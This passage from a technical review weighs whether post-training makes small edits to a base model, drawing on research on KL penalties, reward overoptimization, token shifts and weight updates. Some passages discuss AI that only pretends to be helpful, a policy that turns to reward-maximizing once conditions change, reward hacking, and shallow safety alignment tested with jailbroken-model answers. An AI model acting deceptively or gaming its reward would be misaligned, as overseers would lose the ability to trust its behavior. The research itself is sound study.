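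Calling the reward term "evidence" stretches the word, because nobody has observed anything and the developer sets the term's strength by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account did not explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. This relationship can arise when the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, the formula raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain equals σ√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a model with normally distributed rewards that no policy can gain more without a larger KL divergence.

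The Bayesian reading describes output probabilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what kind of system the training produces. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that RLHF is well described as producing a predictive model that applies some condition to the pretrained distribution, as a prompt would, rather than, for example, an agent that pursues reward. They call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain" and consider a KL penalty a promising way to make it true if the Bayesian result holds in practice.

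They also describe two ways it could fail. First, a model that begins by predicting a helpful agent contains machinery for planning as that agent would. Further training might keep this machinery and discard the predictive machinery around it, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. Second, a fine-tuned model has to store its condition in its weights, while a prompted model can read it from the prompt. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward might take less space in the weights.

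Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model has learned. High scores for helpfulness are consistent with both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". (The later discussion of personas covers conditioning on a character.) Hubinger and colleagues add that models often visibly depart from the Bayesian ideal by converging on one high-scoring style of response, whereas the formula would have kept the relative odds of equally good alternatives unchanged.

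The theorem fixes the optimal probabilities of responses only for the prompts used in training. Two networks could match those probabilities exactly and still behave differently on every other prompt. So even perfect optimisation of the penalised objective would not show that the model is still fundamentally a predictor of text.

### Any policy is the optimum for some reward

The formula for the optimum can run backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

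r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on compared pairs, is based on this identity. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' rewards. Lambert shows that the Z(x) term cancels because it is the same for both responses. This leaves the amount by which training has raised the preferred response's log-probability above its value under the reference model, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. A developer can compute both quantities from the trained and reference models, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

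The same identity undermines the argument for the edit view. If the reward is set to β times the log ratio between any chosen policy and the reference, that policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective. In the three-response example, the policy (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) is the optimum at β = 0.5 for rewards of −1.45, −0.29 and 2.25. A model that answers every question in Latin verse is the optimum for some reward, and so is a model that sabotages code on Tuesdays. Every model anyone could train has the form of a posterior over its reference, so the fact that an aligned model has this form isn't evidence that post-training made a small or orderly change.

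Defending the edit view requires showing that the change is small or simple. KL divergence measures its size. Its simplicity depends on how briefly the reward can be specified. "Prefer Latin verse" is a short instruction, but a reward that reproduces an arbitrary policy may take as long to write down as the policy itself. This measure of simplicity resembles the program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use.

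A change that is simple to describe can still move the policy far from the reference model in KL divergence. Suppose the reward is 1 when a mathematical proof checks and 0 otherwise. If the reference model proves a certain theorem once in a billion attempts, the policy that always proves it is 20.7 nats away. Conversely, a thousand unrelated reactions to a thousand rare prompts could take pages to list but add very little to the average divergence.

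### Which model is the anchor

In the Bayesian reading, the prior is whatever model the developer chose as the reference. At first this was the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues describe the 2019 method of Ziegler and colleagues as training a pretrained language model to maximise reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from the model's initial distribution.

For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI anchored reinforcement learning to the SFT model. The posterior is therefore an update of a model that is already an assistant, and the prior includes whatever SFT changed. Lambert explains that OpenAI also added next-token prediction on pretraining text to the objective, to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. This anchors the model to a body of text, but still lets it differ from the pretrained model in other ways.

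Using an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference can loosen the constraint even if β stays the same. If a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference and repeats the process with the same reward, the exponential factors multiply. After k rounds, the policy is the same as a single round would have produced with β divided by k. In the three-response example, five rounds at β = 0.5 produce exactly the policy in the row for β = 0.1. No round moves the policy more than 0.92 nats from its current reference, but it finishes 4.6 nats from the first one. The divergence recorded during training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the developer replaced the reference.

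Many recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN among those that dropped it. Developers do this because the training runs are longer, a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and they want the policy to explore. Open-Reasoner-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to that model. As of November 2026, Lambert still describes a KL penalty towards a reference as part of most RLHF implementations. An aligned model may therefore have learned its manners in training that used the penalty and its reasoning in training that did not.

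Loose terminology hides these differences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured divergence from GPT-3 models that had already been through SFT, but Aouad and colleagues describe that reference as "the pre-trained policy". Their own reference is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a finished assistant. The research on KL budgets is thus more informative about the distance between two assistants than about the distance between an assistant and its base model.

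### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily drift at random. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and its reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, coding and instruction-following. As accuracy on the new task improved, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old scores almost unchanged, while the SFT models' scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

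To find out why, the team used a small image-recognition network that they could train to completion many times. The network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies were equally good. A quadratic function of the KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot (R² = 0.96). Lambert repeats this figure without mentioning that it comes from the toy network. For the language models, the R² was 0.71, which is still strong but leaves much more of the variation unexplained.

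The divergence that best predicts forgetting is also taken in the opposite direction from the training penalty. It averages over the starting model's responses, so it rises when the model stops doing something it used to do. In the toy network, the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58.

Shenfeld and colleagues also separated the effect of closeness from that of the training method. For the toy task, they calculated which set of correct labels lay closest to the starting network's own answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Staying close to the starting model apparently protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to stay close. They then compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that learned from the model's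 own samples stayed close, whether or not they also used wrong answers as negative examples, and the two that learned from outside data moved further.

They also give a theoretical explanation for rewards of 0 or 1. Sampling from the starting model and keeping only the correct responses produces the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, out of all distributions that are always correct. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the nearest correct policy it can represent. The formula for π* also approaches this filtered distribution as β shrinks to zero. In this special case, unpenalised training gives the Bayesian answer, which is the starting model conditioned on being correct. This is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' warning about collapse, because the policy can remain spread over many responses when they tie for the highest reward,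 but it collapses onto a single response when only that one has the highest reward.

The nearest correct policy may still be far from the starting model. Conditioning on success produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats if the starting model succeeds half the time, and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Developers often train on problems where this divergence is small. Lambert reports that many recipes keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because the algorithm learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Perfect accuracy on those problems requires a divergence of between 0.2 and 1.6 nats. But as the model improves, harder problems can enter that range, and a series of small changes can add up to a large one. The later section on reinforcement learning covers whether such training has taken models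 beyond what their base models could reach in practice.

These results favor the edit view for short training on a single task. They would also help explain why SFT on chemistry lessons weakened the values of Minder and colleagues' models. But Shenfeld and colleagues started from a small assistant model, tested mostly capabilities, and do not explain why divergence on a new task should damage old skills. They also say it is unknown how this relationship behaves at the scale of leading models.

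### What a small divergence can hide

Besides good scores on old benchmarks, developers who add a KL penalty usually hope that a policy close to a reasonable model will itself be reasonable, even where the reward is wrong. Gao and colleagues tested how far this holds when the reward comes from an imperfect model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised policies against the proxies.

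At first the gold reward rises along with the proxy. Then it peaks and falls while the proxy score continues to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found

gold reward = d · (a − b log d)

for reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the proxy. They also studied best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and found that its gold reward follows d · (a − b·d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the decline.

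In these experiments, the explicit penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but with no measurable gain in gold reward, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the conditioning hypothesis concerns how a model generalises, which reward scores don't measure, and that stopping early at a chosen divergence is itself a form of KL control.

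With a better proxy, a model can usefully diverge further from the reference model. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much preference data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Their formula fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons very well. They tested it on best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, so it is unclear how well it applies to reinforcement learning.

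Another result from Gao and colleagues matters more for judging a finished model. Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable improvement. Best-of-n sampling produces only 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and only about 10 at n = 60,000. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes raise the divergence without affecting either reward, and a very small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially with little divergence.

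*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true utility and error, and assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous values are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while delivering no more utility than the reference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference produces a certain glitch once in a billion responses and that the reward model scores it at a million. A policy that produces the glitch once in ten thousand responses raises its average reward by 100 points, even if its other responses are no better, and diverges from the reference by only about 0.001 nats.

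Measurements by Kwa and colleagues give some reassurance. The rewards that two open reward models assigned to sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and found that using the best one in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and barely raise the average reward. If the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of utility, relaxing the penalty improves true utility, though they doubt that real errors are independent. A reward with an upper limit also rules out the catastrophic case. A checker that scores responses 0 or 1 has such a limit, so one glitch can't dominate the average, but the checker can still be wrong.

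*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the reference model itself. Suppose that developers trust certain people, train a model to imitate them, and anchor reinforcement learning to the imitator. Imitation training keeps the imitator from assigning too little probability to what the people do, but the imitator can still assign some probability to things they would never do. If the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it once in a thousand times, a policy that matches the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

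The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues model the imitator as an ideal Bayesian that weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and favors those with short programs. For each hypothesis that fits the data, another makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts behavior that maximizes reward. The second hypothesis loses weight only because its program is longer. A policy that switches to near-maximal reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator, over its entire lifetime, by no more bits than that extra length. More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. They prove that the safe KL budget therefore grows extremely slowly as data is added.

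The argument applies to an SFT anchor as much as to a pretrained one, since both are imitators. It is less clear whether it applies to real networks. The theorem shows that dangerous policies with a low KL penalty exist, but not whether training would find them. A neural network at best roughly approximates the ideal Bayesian, and the agent would have to be capable enough to recognise the strategies that bring near-maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and found that the policy did exploit the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing the usual anchor with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which in theory avoids the problem.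 But the ideal version is intractable, and they lacked the tools to test an approximation.

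## Comparing the outputs of the base and aligned models

A KL divergence reduces the difference between two models to one number, which can be small even when the change matters, so researchers also compare the models' answers directly. They look for the tokens where the two models differ, and they test whether a prompt can make the base model answer like the aligned one. The best-known results favor the edit view, but they come from small models from 2023 and 2024, and some depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

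### Token distribution shift

Zhou and colleagues' main evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis was LIMA, a model that performed well as an assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. This evidence was indirect because it showed that a little data could be enough, but not what the training had changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to observe the change directly, using a four-step procedure.

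1. Give a question to the aligned model and record its answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. For each position in the answer, give the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Find where the aligned model's token ranks in the base model's list.
4. Call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

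For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the positions in 1,000 answers were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. The shares were similar in two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in which the aligned model had been tuned with SFT alone. The project's web page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives the shifted share as 5% to 8%. Most of the shifted tokens were words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to warnings and refusals. Facts mostly fell at unshifted positions. In one answer, for example, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length.

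These results support a limited version of the edit view. On ordinary questions, the base models could usually supply the same facts as their aligned versions, provided they were continuing the aligned model's text. But step 2 returns the base model to that text after every token, so the method doesn't show what the base model would have written by itself. The label "stylistic" is also too broad, because the frequently shifted tokens include "sorry" and "cannot", which can determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request or carries it out.

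### Why a few shifted tokens can be a large change

Suppose an aligned model writes a 400-token answer with 20 shifted positions, and the base model gives the chosen token a probability of 5% at each of them. The probability that the base model samples all 20 tokens is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If the aligned model gives each of those tokens a probability near 1, they add about 60 nats to the log ratio between the two models' probabilities for the answer.

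Unshifted positions can add even more, because the method classifies positions only by token rank. Suppose both models rank the same token first at the other 380 positions, but the aligned model gives it a probability of 99% and the base model 80%. All 380 count as unshifted, yet together they contribute about 81 nats.

Any particular long text is improbable, even under the model that wrote it. A model that gave each of its 400 tokens a probability of 90% would produce that exact answer about once in 2 × 10¹⁸ attempts. But a user only needs an answer that is about as good, and a great many wordings might qualify. The figure of 10⁻²⁶ is therefore right for the exact choices, but it greatly understates the chance of producing equally good content.

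Defenders of the edit view also reply that, once the early choices are made, the base model readily continues the answer as the aligned model would. Lin and colleagues found that the base model's average probability for the aligned model's token rises through the answer and comes close to 1 near the end. If a prompt could raise the probability at each of the 20 positions from 5% to 50%, the chance of making all 20 choices would rise from 10⁻²⁶ to about one in a million.

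Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested this reply by having Llama-3-70B, a base model, draft answers. Whenever the base model's most likely next word had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and they narrowed the base model's range of continuations much as alignment does. The smaller model is less capable, so it probably contributed little beyond direction, but the base model still needed an aligned model to provide that direction.

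The same pattern appears in mathematical reasoning, where the effect of each token is easier to measure. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. The base model's predictions were almost identical to the first version's at more than 83% of positions and to the second's at more than 98%. The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, but took the next token from the second version wherever the predictions diverged. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, less than 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8%.

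This result can support both views. Where the predictions diverged, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time, and the base model wrote the remaining 96% of each solution, so the base model already had much of the necessary skill. But the trained model solved three times as many problems while agreeing with its base almost everywhere, so the share of shifted tokens is a poor measure of what training achieved. Such sparse changes are also not typical of all post-training, since SFT on the same base model changed the predictions at many more positions.

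### Concentration in the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured which parts of a harmful answer show the largest differences between an aligned model's predictions and its base model's. They paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. At each position in those answers, they calculated the KL divergence of the aligned model's next-token probabilities from the base model's, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Gemma models. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

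The team measured the difference between the models along harmful answers, which the aligned models would hardly ever have started. The measurement therefore shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model does. It doesn't show how far apart the models are in the later parts of a refusal, so it doesn't establish that the difference is concentrated in the first tokens of refusals.

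*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the concentration in the opening tokens. A base model given the opening of a refusal will probably continue it, because text usually goes on as it began. SFT and preference training then have little to correct in the later tokens, so most of the learning signal falls on the opening ones. The paper derives this mathematically under an assumption about how confident the base model is before alignment.

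Part of the decline may have nothing to do with alignment. Yang and colleagues found that base and aligned models both become more predictable as they write, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the models' uncertainty jumped and then fell again. Two models that each give almost all the probability to one next word will often favor the same word, so we should expect some convergence late in an answer whatever the training did.

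Alignment can also change a model's outputs throughout a response, not just at the start. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training that rewards a model for reasoning about whether a request is safe. On safety questions, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response, while on general questions it stayed very low. Whether the divergence is concentrated early therefore depends on the training recipe, so an evaluator can't assume that it is for a model whose training is unknown.

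### Recovering aligned answers by prompting

If post-training mostly settles a few early choices, a good prompt should be able to settle them too. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three assistant-style example answers. With it, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the official aligned versions in the team's tests.

The result did not extend to most other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with more base models on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following in two-turn conversations. Only the same two models kept up with their aligned versions on the first turn. Prompted base models did significantly worse on the second turn, possibly because the examples in the prompt contained no follow-up questions.

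A prompted base model may answer as well as the aligned model but still give different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) therefore asked whether prompting could recover the aligned model's own answers. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and two sets of open-ended questions, one of them about controversial topics. They drew five answers from the prompted base model and looked for the one closest to an answer from the aligned model. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems they shared by the number of distinct stems that appeared in either.

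With the best prompts, the Llama 2 base model's answers to the general questions had a similarity of 0.33 to the aligned model's answers, which had an average similarity of 0.34 to one another. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. The prompted base model's answers were therefore about as similar to the aligned model's answers as those were to one another, at least in vocabulary. Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model already has it.

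But the most successful prompts included a summary, written by GPT-4, of the aligned model's own answer to the question. Their success shows that the base model could write up the answer from an outline, which is weaker evidence that it would have chosen the same content by itself. With prompts that lacked such hints, the base model matched the aligned model less closely. The comparison also seems lenient, since it sets the best of five attempts by the base model against an average over the aligned model's answers.

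### Limiting the help the base model receives

A test of the superficial alignment hypothesis has to limit how much help the base model gets, because with enough help almost any model could reproduce almost any answer. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze the base model's layers and trained only its output head to match the aligned model's probabilities as closely as possible. The layers turn the preceding text into a list of numbers, and the output head, a final matrix, converts that list into a score for every possible next token. Training the head can therefore change which tokens the model prefers, but not how it processes the text. They define whatever the head can learn as superficial.

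The table shows their results for Llama 2, including a comparison with base models trained on LIMA's examples. The harmfulness score comes from replies to dangerous requests, and lower is better.

| Test and model size | Base | Trained on LIMA's examples | New output head | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, 7B | 3.7% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Grade-school maths, 13B | 6.6% | 11.4% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
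| Truthfulness, 7B | 34% | 42% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthfulness, 13B | 23% | 51% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmfulness score, 7B | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness score, 13B | 4.34 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new head was enough to remove the harmful replies, so in this sense the safety training was superficial. The models trained on LIMA's examples became slightly more harmful than their base models, which suggests that a small set of good answers can teach a model to be responsive without teaching it to refuse. The new head recovered only 58% of the improvement on maths and 78% on truthfulness.

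One of the maths answers shows what was missing. The base model with the new head laid out a problem about pastries step by step, much like the aligned model, and found the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330. It then gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. That mistake would count as a single shifted token.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also improves a model's ability to reason and use context. Their experiment shows that the improvement needs changes somewhere in the earlier layers. Those changes might build a new ability or only make an inherited one more reliable, and the scores are consistent with both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that there is no reason to define "superficial" as "learnable by one linear layer".

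Their own test measures the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or small additions to the weights, and all of these count towards its length, so the test limits the total information used to help the model. This puts the different arguments for the hypothesis on one scale, and every summary in a prompt would count too. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the researchers search for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on it.

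On grade-school maths, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help, but one of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. For Olmo 3 7B, this took about 5 million bits on the maths test and about 25 million on an instruction-following test. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference on either test. By this measure, post-training shortened the program needed for strong performance by a factor of several hundred to a few thousand.

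This supports the claim that pretraining makes strong performance reachable. It also gives a more exact account of post-training, which stores in the weights the information that a user would otherwise have to supply. Not every case is superficial, however. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on the maths test until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

Part of the reduction may reflect practice on these particular tests, because the models' post-training data included the training sets of both. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate out this effect. The comparison probably also attributes some of midtraining's effect to post-training, because in most of the experiments the pretrained model was the checkpoint from the end of the first training stage.

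### How post-training narrows the range of answers

A base model may be able to give the aligned model's answer and many others besides. What post-training removes is as much a part of the change as what it adds. Yang and colleagues measure the range of answers with the branching factor,

B = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy of the model's answers in nats, a measure of their unpredictability, and N is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that the model is, on average, as unpredictable as if it chose among three equally likely tokens at every step. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by between 2 and 5, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

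In a comparison of OLMo-2's intermediate checkpoints on a story-writing task, SFT accounted for most of the narrowing in the 7-billion-parameter model, and DPO accounted for most of it in the 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of models from another developer, SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or conventional reinforcement learning then reduced it to 2.17.

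In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table combines the two sets of results. The measures differ, so only the pattern within each row is meaningful.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
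|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% | – |
| OLMo-2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Differences in meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Differences in meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |

No training stage is always the main cause of lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct largely to the data. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developer started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, and the new data restored some of the lost variety. The RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base into reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety but were much less accurate.

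Whether the narrowing is a loss depends on which answers disappeared. Lake and colleagues argued that alignment mostly removed poor answers. On their questions, the content the aligned model left out tended to be unhelpful, and its longer answers often presented both sides of a controversy where the base model gave one. Karouzos and colleagues tested this explanation on tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among only the correct ones. On one coding benchmark, less than 10% of the narrowing remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On maths, 57% to 64% remained, and on instruction-following 83% did, so on these tasks the models had mostly lost correct alternatives.

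The trade of variety for quality is clearest in creative writing. With another language model as judge, stories from the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 entirely different ones, while 16 stories generated after post-training had about as much as 2.6. An evaluator who compared only quality would miss this loss. The loss is compatible with the edit view, since a model can lose variety just by giving more weight to some of its existing answers, but it shows that such an edit can be substantial.

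### Are aligned models less like people?

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models with human behavior and found evidence that post-training does more than sharpen the base model's preferences. Sharpening alone would usually leave the model's first choice unchanged. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The researchers gave each model a transcript and measured how much probability it assigned to what the participant did next.

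Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The gap was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The prompt format does not explain the gap, since all the models were given plain transcripts, and chat templates made the instruction-tuned ones even less accurate.

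An overconfident model would score badly on this measure even if it ranked the participant's choice first, so the team also counted how often each model's most probable choice matched the participant's. The post-trained models matched less often, so greater certainty can't fully explain their worse scores. Their most probable choices had also changed, most of all in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training towards correct answers overwrites the human errors and shortcuts that a base model learns from text.

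The gap has grown with successive generations of Qwen models.

| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. The trend is what one would expect under the new-policy view as developers do more post-training, and it suggests that the base model is becoming a less reliable guide to the aligned model's choices. It isn't proof, because the generations differ in many ways and the study did not vary the amount of post-training separately.

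Similarity to people can also depend on the measure. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) examined how often a reply repeats grammatical structures from the previous turn of a conversation. In eight matched pairs, the pretrained models stayed at or near the human level, while every instruction-tuned model exceeded it. But much of the excess came from the number of reusable structures in the instruction-tuned models' replies. Pretrained models had the strongest tendency to repeat a structure because it had just appeared.

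Post-training can also make a model's outputs more like people's. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from an earlier collection of psychology experiments. On new tasks, it predicted people's responses better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations.

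## Comparing the weights and testing whether the change reverses

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's shows the entire change that training made, without depending on an evaluator's choice of prompts as comparisons of outputs do. If post-training is an edit, that change should be compact and easy to undo. Researchers have tested both expectations, but the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

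### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

Post-training normally keeps a network's architecture, so each weight in the aligned model has a counterpart in the base model. Most weights belong to large matrices, several per layer. Subtracting the earlier version of a matrix from the later one gives an update matrix, ΔW. Researchers usually measure its share of nonzero entries, its size (typically the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and its rank.

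The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in it. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. A rank-one update responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output, with a strength that depends on the input. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096, which is called full rank. Writing down a full-rank update of that size takes almost 17 million numbers, while a rank-one update takes about 8,000.

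An update can change a small share of the weights and still have a high rank. For example, an update that changes every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and no others, affects one weight in 4,096 but has full rank. It's also possible for a rank-one update to change every weight.

### How much of the network reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models for which the team reports rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of full rank.

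Most of these comparisons start from an SFT checkpoint, so they don't measure the full change in the weights from base model to assistant. Comparing a finished Tülu 3 assistant with its base model would show that most weights had changed, because SFT had already changed them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is more informative because its developer applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. After more than 8,000 training steps, 86% of its weights were unchanged.

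The KL penalty seems to have little to do with this. In a controlled run, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Mukherjee and colleagues mainly attribute the unchanged weights to training on data close to what the model would write itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while direct preference optimization on unfamiliar data left less than 8% unchanged. So the source of the data mattered more than the algorithm, much as in the earlier experiments on forgetting.

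Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mathematical reason. For each weight, they calculate the Fisher information F, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own responses are to that weight. The average gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust the weight, satisfies

|gradient| ≤ (strength of the learning signal) × √F

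The signal's strength depends on how much the rewards vary in reinforcement learning, while in SFT it grows with how much the example responses differ from the model's own. F is small for many weights because changing them affects all the likely next words in much the same way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that makes drinks more probable raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" together, so the odds between them barely change. Training on the model's own text therefore pushes such weights only weakly. The bound applies to a single training step, so it doesn't limit how far the weights can move over a long run.

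Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new model did at least as well as the first one on every test, which supports but does not prove the idea that the changed weights store the new behavior. At least 90% of the two models' weights were identical, but much of that agreement was guaranteed because the frozen weights could not differ.

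Later results make the location look less special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports that training a random 1% of the weights matched full reinforcement learning, and that different random selections with almost no overlap all worked. Many different sets of weights can evidently support the same improvement, although Zhang and colleagues found that the choice matters. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training the 0.1% of weights with the highest F gave 85% of the full improvement in mathematics, and random selections of equal size did much worse.

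### What number formats hide

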